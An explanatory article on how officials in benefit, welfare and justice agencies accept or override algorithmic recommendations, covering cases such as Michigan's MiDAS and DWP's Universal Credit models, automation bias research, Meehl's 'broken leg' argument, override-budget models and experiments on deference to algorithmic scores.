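# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in public administration

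## Algorithmic recommendations and the official's power to override them

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, which reports of child neglect need a visit, where police patrol and which defendants await trial at home. An algorithm here is any computed procedure that turns data about a case into an output. Some algorithms consist of a few rules written by a person, while others are machine-learning models, whose rules a computer derives from records of past cases. A recommendation is a score, category or proposed action that the algorithm produces and an official sees before deciding the case. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation.

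Officials here are the civil servants, caseworkers, police officers and judges who decide individual cases. The law usually leaves them some discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful decisions. Professional judgement is the trained use of that discretion on the facts of one case, including facts the system does not record, such as a claimant's evident confusion on the telephone. Scholars disagree about how much of either remains once software structures the work. Governments tend to present the override as a safeguard, since the computer advises and a person decides. The safeguard works only if officials override the recommendation when it is wrong and mostly follow it when it is right.

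### Where the algorithm stands in the decision

In a fully automated decision, the output takes effect without an official reviewing it first. Michigan's unemployment agency began using such a system, known as MiDAS, in 2013. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), MiDAS treated any data discrepancy, however minor, as fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. A person looked at the case only if the claimant appealed. The system also averaged people's income instead of reading individual paychecks, which created more discrepancies. The agency charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation in the first two years. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud.

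A recommendation leaves the outcome open until an official accepts or rejects it. Michigan's health department now uses a tool of this kind for the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Before the state pays, the tool reads a case line by line and flags discrepancies, and an eligibility worker then decides what to do about them.

Other tools only choose which cases an official will look at. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants can request an advance while they wait for their first payment. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that scores each request for the probability of fraud or error. If the score passes a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and sends the request to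 a caseworker, who reviews it and approves or refuses the advance. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of other requests, so that a referral by itself reveals little.

Strictly speaking, this caseworker has nothing to override, which keeps her from deferring to the score. But being selected for review also affects claimants, and no official checks the selection before it takes effect. The National Audit Office reported that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals more often than the results of the reviews justified. Caseworkers eventually approved the legitimate requests, with a median delay of one day, but the claimants first had to find additional evidence.

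The boundaries between these types are less firm than agencies suggest. The Department for Work and Pensions' transparency record of December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that a human makes all payment decisions, but it also compares the waiting time for referred requests with that for requests "approved automatically". The promise of a human decision therefore seems to cover refusals but not all approvals. Automatic approval is good for most claimants, but it also means that no caseworker can catch a fraudulent request that passes every automated check.

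Selection tools also have uses outside fraud detection. DWP has another that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in earlier, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. The department estimates that the tool keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears.

### Benefit offices in 2026

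American states have a new financial reason to buy such tools. Under the federal tax and spending law of 2025, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or higher will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to pay in full. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Errors include both overpayments and underpayments, and most are unintentional, as CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* explains.

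Michigan's case reader completed 17,500 reviews within three months, Blake reports. David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that staff could review relatively few cases by hand, while the tool could scan them all and select those most likely to contain an error. It also flags problems within cases. The department says the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every eligibility decision. It has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan wants evidence that the tool works and wants to know whether it makes mistakes on complicated applications or those of second-language speakers, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

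Nevada's tool scores decisions that the state has already made. Its vendor, SAS (2026), describes a monthly list of cases ranked by the likelihood of error and the money at stake, from which caseworkers choose what to investigate. SAS reports that caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months' results. This figure comes from the vendor and does not show how many correct cases staff had to reopen to find the errors. Officials in Nevada and in West Virginia, which has bought the same product, say that it assists caseworkers and does not replace them.

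Florida's plan is vaguer on this point. The legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor whose machine learning would help with "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations", a phrase that does not specify who makes the corrections. The state signed its contract in September, so error rates for payments up to May 2026 cannot show whether the effort has backfired. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) nevertheless suggests that it has, because the state's average rate in those figures rose from 14.49% to 14.61% over three monthly reports.

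In Britain the change is more recent still. DWP's Targeted Case Review programme re-examines existing Universal Credit claims. An agent asks for evidence, interviews the claimant by telephone and looks for incorrect payments. In December 2024 the minister Andrew Western told Parliament that the department picked these cases using simple rules and some random selection, not algorithm-driven risk scoring (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). In 2026 it began testing a machine-learning model to select them (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*). A spokesperson said that DWP staff would always make the decisions on the selected cases.

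DWP has a practical reason to try something better than the old rules. Only 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, against 24% in a random sample drawn for its fraud statistics. The department objects that the random exercise counts errors as small as 10p, while the programme looks for large ones, so the comparison is loose. Even so, four in five of the people it reviewed had a correct claim. How a model would change the agents' work depends on whether they see its score, which the department did not make clear in its statements to IBTimes UK. If they do, each review will start with a kind of recommendation that the claim is probably wrong.

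### One case through the steps of an override

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker applies for food stamps in January. She worked a lot of overtime before Christmas but now has few shifts. The agency's tool averages her wages over the last quarter, finds that her income is above the limit and recommends that the caseworker refuse her application. Her file also contains January pay stubs, which show that she qualifies. Most of what can go wrong in this case has a counterpart in a real programme.

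The caseworker first has to notice the problem, and automation bias may prevent her from doing so. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an official acts on automated advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, as the caseworker would if she refused this claim with the pay stubs on the screen. In an error of omission, an official misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the tool had raised no flag, but the applicant had forgotten to claim for child care costs that would increase her benefit. A caseworker who has come to assume that unflagged claims are correct will miss that. The risk of omission grows with the volume that a tool screens. For example, PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes an algorithm that DWP uses to search the roughly two million messages that pass through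 the Universal Credit journal each month for words that suggest a risk of harm. A claimant who describes danger in unusual words depends on a case manager who still reads unflagged messages carefully.

Officials can also misjudge advice through selective adherence, which means following it more readily when it matches what they already believe, including stereotypes. If the caseworker already suspects that casual workers hide income, she may follow this flag and dismiss another that does not fit her picture of who cheats. Some officials instead show algorithm aversion, rejecting algorithmic advice more readily than equally good advice from a person. An averse caseworker would override this mistaken flag, but she would also override correct recommendations.

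A caseworker who notices an odd result needs evidence about the applicant and about how the tool reached that result, and either can be hard to get. The National Audit Office found that DWP's computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds on a claimant at one time. In 2024-25 the department overpaid an estimated £73 million because it had failed to take account of people's income from other benefits. Information about the tool can also be missing. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, told Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for over a year and a half it had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. A caseworker in that position has only a weak reason to put in the file, because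 she cannot say where the result went wrong.

Officials need the authority to act on evidence as well as the evidence itself. DWP has hired a contractor, TP, to carry out part of its Targeted Case Reviews, and by January 2025 TP had around 2,600 full-time equivalent agents on the work. The agents gather evidence but may not decide entitlement, so they pass any case that needs a decision to someone with that authority, who then relies on an interview that someone else conducted. Lawyers use the term "meaningful human involvement" for the idea that a reviewer must have the authority, competence and information to change the outcome.

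Time matters as much. Accepting the refusal might take our caseworker a minute, while checking the pay stubs and telephoning the employer might take half an hour. Axios reports that states are adopting these tools partly because stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks will soon add to their staff's workload. When an agency buys the tool because it is short of staff, that same shortage leaves its officials too busy to question the tool's recommendations.

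If the caseworker overrides the recommendation, she has to record the departure. The system's design determines whether agreement takes one click and disagreement a form, whether the form offers "wages fluctuate" as a reason, and whether a supervisor must countersign. None of this forbids an override, but it makes overriding take longer, and a caseworker with forty other files will notice the extra minutes.

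Finally, the caseworker has to answer for her decision, and the incentives in American food stamps are lopsided. States Newsroom, citing the Brookings Institution, notes that the payment error rate does not count wrongful refusals of eligible households. If the caseworker mistakenly overrides the tool, the resulting overpayment can count towards this rate, on which her state's costs depend, whereas wrongly refusing an eligible applicant on the tool's recommendation does not. (Underpayments do count, so the incentive is different when the tool proposes too small a benefit.) She may therefore refuse an applicant she thinks is entitled, because a decision in line with the system is easier to explain later. This is a defensive decision rather than automation bias, since she recognises that the recommendation is wrong, and training her to be more sceptical of computers would not prevent it.

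### Why agencies keep an audit trail

An audit trail records what the system recommended, who accepted or rejected the recommendation, when, and why. Agencies keep audit trails for purposes that can conflict.

One is appeal, because the warehouse worker can contest her refusal properly only if someone can reconstruct it, including the averaged wages. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that MiDAS claimants got a human hearing on appeal, but that it was meaningless because nobody could explain the system's determinations. At DWP, claimants seeking advances can appeal "as standard", with no separate process for the model. But a caseworker who does not know that the model referred a request cannot mention it in her reasons, so any record of the model's involvement has to come from the system's own log.

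A second purpose is to correct errors in the system itself. DWP feeds the results of caseworkers' reviews back into the advances model. It also compares them with results from a control group, and on that basis says the model is about three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk. Both uses assume that the caseworkers judged independently, so hiding the scores from them protects the data as well as the claimant. If caseworkers had seen the scores and followed them, the comparison would have overstated the model's performance, and the next version would have been trained on the model's own output.

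The third is supervision of staff. Route Fifty's *Visibility into worker performance is key for states* (2026) argues for software that continuously checks every active food-stamp case and links each finding to the eligibility worker who handled the case, so that managers can coach her. Coaching is a reasonable aim, but a worker who knows her manager will see each error next to her name has one more reason to think about how an override will look.

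Agencies and researchers also use these records to calculate an acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that officials leave unchanged. A rate of 95% could come from an accurate tool and attentive staff, or from a poor tool and staff who have stopped checking, and only a separate judgement of which recommendations were right can distinguish the two. Often the rate is not available. DWP told members of Parliament that over three years its staff had rejected around 7,000 advance requests that the model had identified as high-risk (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department withholds the scale of the model's use from its transparency record, so readers cannot work out from the two documents how many flagged requests caseworkers looked at and approved.

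## The argument that removing subjectivity removes professional judgement

Agencies often defend recommendation tools by saying that they make decisions less subjective. A common objection is that an agency cannot remove subjectivity without also removing the professional judgement it needs for unusual cases. The objection has three premises: rules and models fit the cases their makers knew about, some facts that matter to a decision never enter the record in a form the system can use, and officials who are not allowed to act on such facts eventually stop looking for them. If all three are true, an agency that pursues consistency loses its ability to notice exceptions, and letting officials override the tool later will not restore it.

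### Cases that the rules did not foresee

The first premise is easy to accept. People who write an income rule have a typical claimant in mind, and a machine-learning model weighs each feature according to past cases. Averaging a quarter's wages gives an accurate income for a clerk on a fixed salary, but overstates the current income of a warehouse worker whose overtime has just ended. The premise matters much more in some programmes than in others. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, point out that some laws have an if/then structure, which programmers can turn into a decision tree, while others only list the interests that an official must weigh. An official can decide much of a child benefit claim from the child's age, but cannot decide whether a child is safe at home from any short list of facts.

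Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of why some facts stay outside the rules. Lipsky gives three reasons why teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with citizens, whom he calls "street-level bureaucrats", have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. First, some of their work is too complicated for a programmed format. A police officer, for example, cannot carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, some of their work calls for a response to the person. People want similar crimes to receive similar sentences, but they also want a judge to consider what was unusual about each case. Third, discretion supports the workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. This third reason may explain why discretion survives, but it is not evidence that discretion improves decisions.

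He also doubted that more rules mean less discretion. American welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that officials could follow only the basic ones consistently. Police officers had so many laws to enforce that they had to choose which ones to apply. The objection is therefore wrong if it assumes that every new rule removes a little judgement.

Lipsky did not idealise the officials either. He mentions prison guards who filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean little more than a dirty look. Heavy caseloads force even well-meaning officials to sort people into types and handle each type by routine, and at worst they resort to favouritism and stereotypes. The official whom an algorithm replaces or advises usually has rough categories of her own, which nobody has written down or checked. It is therefore unfair to compare the algorithm with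 an official who has a whole afternoon for each claimant.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis recount two Dutch histories that provide the best-known evidence on whether officials, over time, stop looking for facts they cannot use. One concerns student grants. Until the 1960s, grant officers at the education ministry knew many of their students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing and sometimes contacted the dean about their progress. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print letters.

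Standardisation then spread from the final step of the process to the earlier ones. To print decisions from a template, the department had to define categories of decision. These categories let officers assess more cases by a standard method, which needed only certain facts, so the department could standardise the collection of facts as well. By the early 1980s the officers could only accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer issued the decisions. An official assessed the application only if the student objected.

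The handling of traffic fines changed faster. A Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could once let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central collection agency around cameras and fixed fines. A missing sign no longer reduced the fine, because the law did not allow it and the agency employed people to enter data and process payments, not to make legal assessments.

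These histories support a version of the third premise that is more about organisations than about psychology. The grant officers may have stayed as curious as before, but the form no longer had space for what they used to find out, and eventually the agency stopped employing them. Bovens and Zouridis do not explain why the officers accepted the computer's proposals while they could still reject them.

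Discretion in these agencies moved from caseworkers to the people who designed the systems. Designers had to decide what a vague term in the law meant before they could program it, and their choice then applied to everyone. The student grant system contained one such interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading of a rule affects everyone the system covers, not just one caseworker's clients, though a court can also correct the error for everyone at once.

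*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had marked the case as a possible fraud risk or because the case had an international aspect and the database lacked information. A system can detect an empty field but not a relevant fact for which it has no field, so a family whose circumstances are unusual in a way that nobody thought to record will be among the 77%, and no civil servant will judge its case.

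The same chapter also describes research that goes against the original thesis. Inspectors whose agencies introduced electronic enforcement systems acted strategically to protect their freedom of choice. Another study found that officials in highly automated agencies still interpreted rules and that the technology had concealed their discretion. In complex areas of law, officials could influence the result through the information they entered. British scholars of social work have also debated whether discretion survives in their field. Evans and Harris return to Lipsky to address that question in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, whose title suggests they think it does.

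If officials keep making exceptions by changing the data they enter, then they are still looking for cases that warrant them, and the third premise is too strong. But their agency learns nothing from these exceptions. If an official enters a lower wage figure to get the result she thinks is right, the audit trail will show that she accepted the recommendation.

### The case for consistency

The argument for reducing subjectivity starts from how much decisions currently depend on which official makes them. In "Refugee Roulette" (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed American asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a gap,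 since they had the same nationality and went to the same court. The data cannot show which judge was closer to the right answer, but they cannot both have been right about comparable groups of people, and the applicants did not choose their judge.

The old Dutch grant office had similar problems on a smaller scale. Its head once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officers gave young women smaller grants on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis remark that an expert system will not look out of the window to see whether the applicant came by car. Such a system will not find out that the car was borrowed either, but the head of the department apparently did not find this out himself.

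In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the accuracy of two ways of predicting an outcome, such as success in training or reoffending, from information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines it in the same way every time. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found almost none in which the experts clearly did better. "Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction" (Grove et al., 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experience did not remove the gap, and the experts did relatively worse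 when the information included an interview.

The result about interviews is a problem for defenders of professional judgement, because officials are supposed to use interviews to pick up relevant information that is not on the form. People also seem to pick up a great deal in interviews that does not predict anything.

These studies are less relevant to some kinds of administrative decision because they compare predictions with outcomes that can be observed later. A food-stamp caseworker mostly has to establish facts and apply a legal test to them, and a formula with the wrong income figure will be wrong however well it combines its inputs. The studies also report averages, so a formula could beat experts overall and still fail almost everyone in a small group that its makers overlooked. Grove and Meehl suggested in 1996 that the few studies in which experts did better might reflect chance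 and the experts having more information than the formula. An official who has information that the tool lacks is in the same position as those experts.

For rule-based decisions, Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that legal quality improved strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system supported only part of the decision, because civil servants then relied on the system too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that having an official work through a screen may be worse than both the old caseworker model and full automation. Most recommendation tools create that arrangement. However, measuring legal quality favours software, because decisions score well for applying the rule correctly even where the rule produces an absurd result.

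### Meehl's broken leg

Meehl himself described when an expert should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on facts such as his age and temperament. If his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would stick with the formula. The broken leg is an objective fact, it obviously affects whether he will go, and it is too rare to have influenced the formula. The warehouse worker's January pay stubs are the same kind of evidence.

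The example supports only a small number of overrides when the tool is good, although it is sometimes used to justify overriding in general. Suppose an agency's tool recommends either approval or refusal and is right in 90 cases out of 100. An official with perfect knowledge would override it ten times. An official who overrides it 30 times is wrong in at least 20 of those cases. Even if she catches all ten of the tool's errors, she makes 80 correct decisions, ten fewer than if she had followed every recommendation.

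Before she learns anything more, the odds are nine to one that the recommendation is right. An override is more likely to be right than the recommendation only if she finds a fact that is more than nine times as common when the tool is wrong as when it is right. A pay stub showing a much lower wage probably meets that standard. A claimant who sounds evasive on the telephone almost certainly does not, because many honest people sound evasive when a government office calls.

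The evidence needed to justify an override can be weaker if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If wrongly refusing food stamps does three times as much harm as wrongly paying them, the caseworker should override a refusal once the fact is more than three times as common among the tool's errors as among its correct refusals. Weaker evidence is also enough when the tool is less accurate. If it is right 60% of the time, the ratio need only be just over 1.5. When almost all of a system's findings are wrong, as with the MiDAS fraud findings that Michigan's auditor reviewed, officials should override nearly all of them. How rare overrides should be therefore depends on the tool, and an agency that does not measure its tool's accuracy has no basis for telling officials how often to disagree with it.

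Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment" (1989) that experts who are free to depart from a formula will find too many exceptions, or "broken legs", and lose more accuracy than they gain. Later studies of overrides by caseworkers and judges have tried to determine whether they do the same.

### Two meanings of subjectivity

Much of the disagreement arises because "subjectivity" can mean two things. It can mean arbitrary variation, where the result depends on which official gets the file. It can also mean judgement on the particular case, where the result depends on a fact about the claimant that the rule does not cover. A decision can be thought of as the sum of four parts: the rule's answer on the recorded facts, an adjustment for relevant facts outside the record, the official's personal leaning, and chance. An agency that requires everyone to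 follow the rule removes the last three together. Advocates of consistency want to remove leaning and chance, while critics want to keep the adjustment.

An agency could in principle separate judgement from personal leaning and chance by giving several officials the same complete file, including a recording of the interview, and asking each to decide without consulting the others. If the officials disagree with each other, the cause is leaning or chance. If they agree with each other but not with the rule, they are probably responding to something in the case. Ordinary case records cannot show this, because only one official decides each case. "Refugee Roulette" used such records to show that some judges grant asylum far more often than others, but the records cannot show which grants depended on a fact that other judges would have missed.

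Officials can agree with each other and still judge badly. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the smaller grants for women came from an informal code in the Dutch office. The officers may well have applied that code consistently, but it was still a stereotype. Somebody has to examine why officials make exceptions, as well as how often.

Agencies can reduce arbitrary variation and still leave room for the particular case. "Refugee Roulette" recommended better training and more effective and independent appeals rather than quotas for asylum grants. These measures should bring the extreme judges closer to their colleagues without telling any of them to ignore evidence. An agency can also turn frequent exceptions into rules. If many claimants have just lost their overtime, it can add a question about recent changes in hours to the form, so that both the tool and the caseworker have this information.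 For the remaining cases, Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithm does not cover, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess an individual's situation on request. All of these measures take staff time, and the last two depend on claimants knowing that they can ask.

One kind of subjectivity can be reduced, at least partly, without reducing the other, so removing subjectivity does not have to remove professional judgement. The objection is stronger as a description of what agencies tend to do. The cheapest way to make decisions consistent is to stop officials from departing from the rule, and agencies that automate to save money will be drawn to it.

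The separation will also never be complete, because an official who is allowed to act on relevant facts can also act on prejudice. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) model this formally in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. In their model, an official sees information about a person that the algorithm does not. She may use it deliberately, because it is relevant, or unconsciously, because of a bias about race or gender, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which.

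### Limiting the number of overrides

An agency that cannot distinguish good exceptions from bad ones might limit how many each official can make. Even without a formal limit, overrides can be scarce, because there are only so many beds or because a supervisor will agree only so many times. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) ask how an ideal official would use a limited number of overrides.

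In the model, two households compete for one place in each period. The default policy gives the place to the household that is worse off, but the official can override it when the other household would benefit more. The gain from the override, written Δ, is the difference between the two households' benefits. Δ is zero when the default already picks the household that benefits more, which happens half of the time if benefits are unrelated to need. The official can use K overrides over T periods. She sees the gain in the current period but does not know the gains in later periods.

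Her best strategy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving the override. If V(τ, k) is the total welfare she can expect with τ periods and k overrides left, the threshold is V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1), the difference in expected welfare between entering the next period with the override and entering it without. The more overrides she has left, the lower the threshold.

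Suppose she has one override to use over two periods. If she saves it, she can expect to gain the average value of Δ in the second period, so that average is her threshold in the first. If the households' benefits follow an exponential distribution (many small benefits and a few large ones) with a mean of 10 points, the average gain is 5 points, and the chance that the first gain reaches it is about 30%. If the mean benefit is 100 points, the threshold rises to 50 and the chance is still 30%. If she reaches the last period with her override unused, she uses it for any gain, so the overall chance of an override in that period is about 35%.

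Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. Multiplying all the benefits by the same number does not change how often the ideal official overrides; only the shape of the distribution matters. When a few cases offer enormous gains and most offer little, she waits. In one extreme example, her chance of using a single override in the first of two periods falls below 1%. When gains are all of similar size, she has little reason to wait and uses her overrides more evenly or earlier. An acceptance rate therefore cannot show how much good the overrides do, since two offices could override equally often while one prevents minor inconvenience and the other prevents disasters.

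The model leaves out the main difficulty Meehl raised, because its official always knows the true gain and so cannot mistake evasiveness for a broken leg. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that a threshold could still work with uncertain information if it were applied to the expected gain, but leave this for future research. The default in their model correctly finds the neediest household, and the official overrides it because she is pursuing a different goal, the largest total benefit. Many citizens would want her to follow the policy.

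The model also makes it harder to distinguish arbitrary variation from judgement. Its ideal official has no prejudices and makes no errors, yet she treats identical pairs of households differently depending on how many periods and overrides remain. To a household that arrives at the wrong time, this will seem as arbitrary as being assigned a less favourable judge.

Pokharel and colleagues used records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014 to see whether real behaviour resembles the model. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Because the caseworkers had no algorithm to override, the researchers fitted a small decision tree to 34 facts about each household to recover their usual practice, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. Some of these overrides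 may therefore just be cases that a small tree predicts badly.

Placements did vary with the supply of beds. When about four more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would place a household in shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. Departures from shelter raised those odds by 16%. Caseworkers also placed more households predicted for shelter in transitional housing when places there opened, but that result was statistically weak. Overrides were more common on Mondays than on other weekdays, and in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in November or December.

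Pokharel and colleagues are cautious about what caused these patterns. The households that caseworkers see on a Monday may have had a worse weekend than the usual applicants, which could produce more unusual placements even if caseworkers were not rationing overrides. The effect of vacancies fits the model, but it also fits the simpler idea that people give out more of something when they have more of it. Still, the St. Louis data suggest that whether a household becomes an exception depends partly on the week it applies.

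Tschiatschek and colleagues model a policymaker who chooses an algorithm to serve a goal, such as lower unemployment, and social values, such as equal treatment of groups. An official reviews the algorithm's recommendations but may change only a small share of them. The researchers prove that even with this limit, a policymaker who doesn't account for the official's changes can choose the wrong algorithm.

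A simulation on a public dataset of 506 Boston housing records illustrates the problem. The simulated policymaker gave particular weights to two fairness goals. Many other combinations of weights changed no more than 1% of the decisions, or about five records. An official who can change five decisions could therefore replace the policymaker's priorities with quite different ones. In another test, correcting recommendations to match the true answers in the data could move the results further from the fairness goals, because those answers reflected existing inequalities.

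No officials took part in the study, and nothing in it suggests that real caseworkers would use a few overrides in this way. Some of its numbers are also weak: in a test with several simulated officials, the policymaker's preferred algorithm was right only 45% of the time on new data, although the two possible answers were about equally common in the dataset. The finding about small limits is more useful because it requires only that a few decisions could shift the balance between goals, and a cap doesn't control which decisions officials change.

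A cap also makes more sense for some services than for others. Transitional housing in St. Louis was scarce, so a place given to one household was unavailable to another, which could justify saving an exception for a needier case. But paying food stamps to one eligible applicant does not use up another's benefit. A caseworker who has already used her overrides for the month will have to refuse the warehouse worker, even though the worker's pay stubs show that she qualifies.

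## Experiments on whether officials follow algorithmic advice too readily

Acceptance rates cannot show whether officials catch a tool's mistakes, but experimenters can plant an error, or at least a contradiction, and see how officials respond. The experiments with officials described here found less blind deference than warnings about automation bias would suggest, but their tasks were much easier than casework.

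### Automation bias in a flight simulator

The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. A report to NASA by Skitka, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, and said that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

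Each student dealt with 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid made even more errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

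In a questionnaire afterwards, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They may have trusted it more during the task than they said later. Still, people who underrated the aid followed most of its mistakes, so training that only lowers officials' trust in a tool may not change much.

Aviation Today (2000) treated the results as a warning about modern cockpit design, but the aid also helped. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid averaged 83 correct responses, against 72 for those without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were about 89 and 84. Without the aid, the students would have avoided most of the omissions and all of the commission errors, but they would have made more errors in total.

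### Algorithms compared with human experts

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether the same deference appears in administrative decisions. They ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. They had in mind the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good record. The first two experiments used members of the public, since ordinary citizens sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants from national and local government.

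For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told a random half of the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and told the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The three teachers' scores were always 4, 6 and 8. The teacher with the 4 had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of the other two had the negative one. Participants therefore had to choose between the teacher with the worst score and the teacher with the worst evaluation.

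The table shows how many participants followed the score, meaning they let go of the teacher who scored 4. The odds ratio compares the odds of following an algorithm's score with the odds of following the consultants' score, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Date | Participants | Followed algorithm | Followed consultants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
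| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

Citizens treated the two kinds of score about equally, and civil servants were less willing to follow the algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias. With the two groups of citizens combined, the interval runs from 0.77 to 1.48, so the researchers could have missed a real difference of up to about four percentage points, though a large difference is unlikely.

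Their test included a human adviser, unlike the one in the flight simulator. A participant who followed every score, whoever had produced it, would not raise the odds ratio. But in every condition, fewer than one in eight participants followed the score, so few can have been following scores regardless of their source.

More seriously, the scenario has no right answer, so the experiment shows that participants were willing to override the score but not whether they were good at it. They read that the score was 95% accurate but read nothing about the accuracy of the written evaluation. By Meehl's reasoning about broken legs, they needed strong evidence to override such a score, and one paragraph from a human resources officer may not be strong enough. They may have shown healthy independence, rejected good advice because it came as a number, or simply not believed the 95% figure.

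### Advice that matches a stereotype

The March 2020 experiment also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for half of the participants and the surname El Amrani for the other half. El Amrani is a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go and 8.6% let the Dutch teacher go, an odds ratio of 1.50.

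This result is weaker than it may sound. The percentages correspond to about 47 people out of 383 and 35 out of 409. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.95 to 2.40, which includes 1 (no effect). The result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), though that test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction beforehand.

Most of the difference also came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, 6.2% followed the score for the Dutch teacher and 12.9% for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Among participants given an algorithm's score, the shares were 10.6% and 11.6%. The contrast between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.147), and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably conclude that selective adherence did not depend on the source of the advice. But the experiment provides little direct evidence of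 selective adherence to algorithms, and none for their further prediction that an algorithm's apparent objectivity would make people more willing to act on a prejudice.

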